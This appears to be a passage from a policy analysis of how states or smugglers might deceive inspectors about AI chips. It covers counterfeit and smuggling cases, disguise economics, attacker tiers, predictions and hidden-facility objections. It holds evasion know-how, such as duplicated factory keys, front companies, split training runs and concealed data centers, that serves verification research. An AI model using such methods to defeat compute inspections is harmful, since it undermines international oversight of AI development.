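| Acetone-resistant coating | Solvent swab | A harder coating | Unknown | Unknown | Examination at SMT |
| VisionTech | Certificates and a quick look | Signed statements, false markings | About $1 million in refunds | About three years | Complaints, undercover purchases |
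| L-3's memory chips | Test of 18 samples | Genuine samples, then counterfeits | Unknown | Under two years | A rising failure rate |
| Vasquez | Laboratory report | A version without the failed tests | Unknown | About six years | Undercover purchases, messages |
| Super Micro's customer | Audits, a government visit | Dummies, stickers, false leases, insiders | About 100 workers for one audit | Up to 29 months | Not public |
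| Sandkyan labels | Labels and export papers | An invented brand | Unknown | Up to 18 months | An undercover agent |
| Sophgo's order | The foundry's check of its customer | Another company's name | Unknown, besides $500 million for wafers | 9 to 21 months | Teardown of a card on sale |
| Soviet typewriters | Searches for signals and hidden parts | Bugs that resembled a metal bar and could switch off | Unknown | About eight years | A French warning, then X-rays |
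| NSA's network equipment | The maker's name and an intact box | Opening and resealing in transit | Unknown | Unknown | A leaked document |
| Israel's pagers | Scanners, disassembly, the product's reputation | A hidden explosive, an invented history | Unknown | Seven months | The attack |

The 29 months run from about October 2023, when the scheme began according to the indictment cited by AsiaOne, to the charges in March 2026. Investigators may have known about the scheme well before the charges. The cost column is mostly empty because prosecutors report how much forgers sold rather than how much they spent. Even the $500 million is not a cost of deception, since Huawei would have had to pay a foundry for the wafers anyway.

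Eight of the ten forgers apparently started with genuine hardware and gave it a false age, owner, destination or history. The other two cases are the dummy servers, which only had to look right in a warehouse, and the pagers, which Mossad had to build around an explosive. Genuine hardware is attractive because it already passes the tests that are hardest for a counterfeit to pass.

Commercial forgers also did little more than the buyer's check required. Leon Hamiter, the consultant who certifies distributors, told McHale about an equipment maker that had asked a distributor for a part with a recent date code. The distributor couldn't find one, so it changed the date on an older part. VisionTech cleaned leads with erasers because many of its customers didn't inspect parts closely enough to notice.

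The state operations went further. The Soviet bugs had features to counter four search methods, and the explosive in the pagers was hard to find even in a disassembled unit. This is probably because failure would have had worse consequences for the states. VisionTech had to refund a rejected lot, whereas the discovery of one pager could have ended Israel's operation. A state is therefore likely to prepare for somewhat more than the check it expects.

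There is less clear evidence that forgers turn to false documents and insiders when physical tests improve. The Super Micro case fits this pattern, since insiders allegedly got shipment holds lifted and then arranged a friendly audit. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea also covers a conspiracy to obstruct justice, and the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce Department's officer. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for exports of AI servers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that they include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees.

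But VisionTech relied on false certificates when its customers hardly tested the parts. Forgers use false papers whenever they are cheap to forge. Better physical tests probably just leave forgers with fewer alternatives.

As far as is publicly known, none of the ten forgers was caught by the check it had prepared for. The cases make inspection look worse than it is, because when a routine check works, the buyer sends the parts back and nobody writes a case history. Routine checks caught most of the hundreds of suspect parts that companies report to ERAI each year.

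### What a broker can afford

Sharpe heard in the Shenzhen market in 2008 that local brokers and manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits at 70% below the genuine price, aware that up to 15% might not work. This is hearsay from a single visit, but it gives a rough idea of the counterfeiter's budget. If the genuine part costs $100, the counterfeiter receives $30, which has to cover the used chip, labor, coating, printing and a profit. Even if 15% of the parts fail, the buyer pays only about $35 per working part.

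A better disguise is worth its cost only if it brings in enough additional sales. If each part sells for s, and the disguise raises the share that pass from q₁ to q₂, the counterfeiter can spend at most

s(q₂ − q₁)

more per part. Suppose half of the $30 parts pass and a better coating would raise that to 90%. The coating is then worth up to $12 a part, or $120,000 for 10,000 parts, including whatever it cost to develop. A workshop could develop a new coating for that, but not a new die. This may be why inspectors have found so many coated and relabeled chips and so few convincing copies.

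Suppose a state spends $50 million to disguise 10,000 AI chips, or $5,000 per chip. A workshop would have to sell almost 1.7 million of its $30 parts to take in $50 million. VisionTech took in less than a third of that amount from counterfeits over three years.

The contrast between the broker and the state shrinks for expensive chips, because the broker's limit is a share of the price. On a $30,000 processor, 30% is $9,000, more than the state in this example spends per chip. Smugglers of genuine processors don't have to offer a discount either. Just 1% of the Super Micro scheme's $2.5 billion in sales would have given the people behind it $25 million for concealment. The price limit explains why a counterfeit amplifier is crude, but a large smuggling ring could still afford to hire engineers.

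Unlike a commercial counterfeiter, a state doesn't have to earn back what it spends on forgery. It can fund years of research before it knows whether a method works, then use that method on a few thousand chips that it never sells.

### How capable a state attacker is

RAND, a US research institute, published a ranking of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on the theft of trained AI models. RAND uses the same ranking in its later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Each category, called an operational capacity or OC, has an approximate upper limit:

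| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

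RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The $50 million example falls between the two categories, since it is too expensive to be routine but would use only a twentieth of the largest budget.

The budgets also understate the resources a state can use in an operation. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 per person, which leaves little for equipment. RAND assumes that the state already has the infrastructure, and notes that a further attack costs such a state much less than building the capability did. If a state's laboratories already examine foreign chips, disguising 10,000 chips might cost well under $50 million.

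RAND's categories describe attackers who have to break into someone else's organization. A state that wants to deceive inspectors about its own chips already controls the chips and the building they are in. RAND's experts also agreed less about what the most capable attackers can do than about what ordinary criminals can do. The ranking is therefore useful for comparing attackers' resources but not for estimating their chance of success.

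*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applies a similar ranking to AI chips. Commercial actors would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licensing software. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically. A state with a failure-analysis laboratory could open chips, probe them and edit their circuits.

Ansari argues, however, that doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for a state. Ansari sees a greater danger in a backdoor added during design, fabrication or packaging, because every chip in the production run would contain it.

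Ansari gives no cost per chip, so the argument depends on how many chips survive. A method that always destroys the chip is useless for hiding one, since the state would have the identity of a processor that no longer computes. If each attempt costs c, a chip is worth G and a share y survive, then each usable disguised chip costs

(c + (1 − y)G) / y.

With c = $5,000 and G = $30,000, this is about $8,900 per disguised chip if 90% of chips survive, $16,700 if 75% do, and $40,000 if half do. At 50% survival, buying a second chip would be cheaper, if the state could get one. At 75%, disguising 10,000 chips would cost $167 million, a large sum but within the top category.

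A state may accept such losses when it has no better supply. Huawei kept making its 910C processor even though, according to CSIS, about a quarter of the processors did not survive packaging. Those losses came from manufacturing rather than tampering.

Time is another constraint. At a hypothetical rate of one chip per workstation per day, 20 workstations would need 500 days to process 10,000 chips. A state could wait that long, but a broker with unsold stock probably could not. Commercial frauds can also last, however, as Vasquez's did for six years.

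In the smuggling cases, private smugglers also used front companies and insiders. A bigger difference is that a state controls the site. Its government decides when foreign inspectors get visas, which buildings they enter and whether they can bring their equipment. It can also arrest an employee who talks to them. In the pager operation, Israel bombed inspection equipment in Lebanon, but a state that hosts inspectors can hold their equipment in customs.

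The state may also own the chips it disguises, in which case there would be no deceived buyer to complain. Four of the ten cases in the table (the acetone-resistant coating, VisionTech, L-3's memory chips and the typewriters) came to light because a buyer or owner wanted to know the truth. If the state owns the chips, discovery would depend instead on undercover agents, leaks, informants and outside teardowns, and teardowns require a chip that someone has sold or lost.

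### Six predictions

Suppose that within the next five years a state tries to deceive inspectors about at least 10,000 AI chips, and that the inspectors use a registry, attestation and occasional visits. The percentages below are judgments rather than calculations from the ten cases, and they reflect the objections in the next part.

1. The chips that do the hidden work will be genuine, with a false owner, location or purpose. Replicas will appear only where inspectors look without testing. Confidence is 90%. Finding a large number of imitation processors that passed attestation would count against this.
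2. False papers, front companies and insiders will contribute more to the deception than changes to the chips. Confidence is 85%. A large operation with accurate ownership records, no inside help and thousands of altered chips would count against it.
3. The state will prepare for the checks it knows about, with some margin, and leave traces that a different check could find. Confidence is 75%. Disguised chips that also withstood several tests the inspectors had kept secret would count against it.
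4. The state will not extract keys one by one from more than 1,000 current processors. Confidence is 80%. More than 1,000 registered chips with signs of probing, whose keys still answered from somewhere else, would count against it.
5. If the deception concerns an international limit on computing, more of the hidden chips will be ones the state never declared than ones it declared and then disguised. Confidence is 65%. A violation in which most of the missing chips were on the inspectors' list would count against it.
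6. The operation will last more than a year, and something other than a scheduled check will expose it. Confidence is 65%. A routine visit or a failed attestation that led to its discovery within months would count against it.

The last prediction is hard to test fairly because undiscovered operations are never counted. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before discovery, and many of the security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of state attacks they knew of had never become public.

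The third prediction matters most for inspectors, because it implies that they gain by varying their tests. A large forgery is also easier for them to catch. If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a fleet are disguised, and inspectors detect half of the disguised chips they examine, each random draw has a 5% chance of exposing one. They need 59 draws for a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If the same 10,000 chips are in a fleet of a million, they need 598. Either number is manageable, under the same conditions as for any random sample.

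### Objections

A forger cannot imitate a key by copying a chip's appearance, as the dummy servers illustrate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of putting a private key or physical fingerprint in every chip as high, with a development time of one to three years.

The objection supports the prediction that a state will use genuine chips, because only they have valid keys. Keys do not help inspectors detect a false owner or an undeclared chip. They also prove less when the state controls the factory. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) notes that an untrusted manufacturer can compromise the component that authenticates the rest of the system. A state-controlled factory could give two chips the same key without anyone having to extract it. Inspectors would notice only if they found both chips or if the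 chips gave inconsistent answers.

**Extracting one chip's key does not necessarily reveal another's.** If every chip has a unique key, the cost of physical extraction rises with the number of chips, which is the main reason to doubt that a state would do it thousands of times. But a state would pay only once to find a flaw in shared firmware or steal a signing key. If either cost $50 million, that would be $5,000 a chip for 10,000 chips, but only $50 a chip for a million. Inspectors should therefore worry more about anything all the processors share than about a laboratory that can open one of them.

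Individual chips are still not fully protected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against OC5 attackers. Ansari cites the same range for on-chip measurement of computing, followed by four years for widespread deployment, so the two estimates may share a source. If these estimates are right and work began now, most AI chips would have such protection between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

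Until then, tamper-evident hardware is a more realistic aim than tamper-proof hardware. Ansari compares it to nuclear inspections, where a state may be able to break a seal but can't easily hide that it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise calls for random inspections wherever a chip's secure start-up is only tamper-evident.

**Large data centers are hard to hide.** *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors can usually find a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal it. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one with an array of them stands out in satellite images.

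A smaller facility is much harder to recognize. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. A state could therefore spread the 10,000 chips over ten buildings. Training one large model on all of them would then be harder, though Ansari cites companies that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

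The threshold is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also says that intelligence services can probably locate data centers of about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis, whose image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence services may do better than the classifier, but may do worse if a state deliberately hides a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

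There also seem to be enough untraced chips to fill them. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million. Small companies buy chips too, so an untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden, but 10,000 would be only 1% of that million.

Construction is still difficult at unusual sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle hide a data center with 100,000 H100s under the sea. Satellites would be more likely to detect it while ships were laying cables or servicing it, provided someone was watching those ships and the yards where workers built the modules. A data center in a mine or excavated cavity would be easier to maintain. This objection limits confidence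 in the prediction about undeclared chips to 65%, though it matters mainly for very large sites.

A state may not need to disguise chips, because it could rent computing from a company abroad through a front customer. The chips would be genuine, correctly registered and where their owner said they were, so they would pass every authentication check. A customer can also split the work into runs too small to attract attention. According to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, the training of BLOOM, an older language model, could in theory have been divided into 58 such runs. Only the cloud company's knowledge of its customers would help, so detection would again depend on checking documents and people.

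Renting has disadvantages for military or secret work, because the cloud company can see who pays, how much computing they use and when. It can also end the contract. A state that needs dependable access will still want its own chips.

China could make the chips. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its capacity to them, and several million with much less of it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, is more doubtful. It argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even 4 million Huawei processors in 2027 would not make up for their inferior quality, and that Huawei's plans for 2026 included a new chip less powerful than its best existing one. These views are partly compatible, because one concerns the number of dies and the other their total performance. The dies also need high-bandwidth memory, which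 China has had trouble making.

If domestic chips become good enough, a state has less reason to smuggle foreign ones and disguise their location. But an agreement to limit computing would also cover its domestic chips. The state could leave part of a factory's output out of its declaration, which would be far cheaper than disguising registered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for advanced AI chips infeasible today. False production records at a known factory seem more plausible, so inspectors would have to monitor wafers as well as data centers.

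**A state may rely on brokers.** It can buy hidden chips from smugglers without organizing the smuggling itself, and the smugglers may not know who the final customer is. The Justice Department's case about chips allegedly bound for China through Thailand involves three private individuals and a hardware company in California, not a government. Such an operation would look the same from outside whether the final buyer was a company or an army.

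This objection is the hardest to answer because it blurs the distinction the predictions depend on. A state that worked through brokers would give up some of its advantages, because brokers have to recruit workers, pay shippers and exchange messages, and they can testify against each other in court. But the state could remove the brokers' spending limit by paying them more. A premium of $5,000 per chip would give a broker the same budget for concealment as the state in the example. Inspectors who find a surprisingly expensive disguise can therefore conclude that someone was willing to pay for it, but not that a government built it.

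### AI tools for attack and defense

AI models are now good at finding flaws in software, which could help both the state and the chip's manufacturer. A state that holds the chips can study their firmware for as long as it likes. The manufacturer can search the same firmware first, using source code and design documents that the state may lack, and release an update to fix any flaws it finds. Inspectors can then reject chips whose attestation reports still list the old version. An update cannot change start-up code that the factory has permanently built into the chip, so a flaw there remains until the owner replaces the chip, and it may affect every chip of that model.

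AI can also help write computer-checked proofs that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Such proofs favor inspectors more clearly, especially for a small security processor that two rival governments both have to trust. Each government could check the proof on its own computers without trusting whoever wrote it. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as designed, and it would not rule out physical tampering, a duplicate key from the factory or an undeclared chip.

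So better software will probably push forgers to rely more on false documents and on people, and AI may help them more with those. A language model could quickly write most of an invented product history like the one behind Israel's pagers, and check that its dates agree. Inspectors can use the same models to compare leases, shipping records and electricity bills from many sites, but a state that controls the sites can decide which records the inspectors get.
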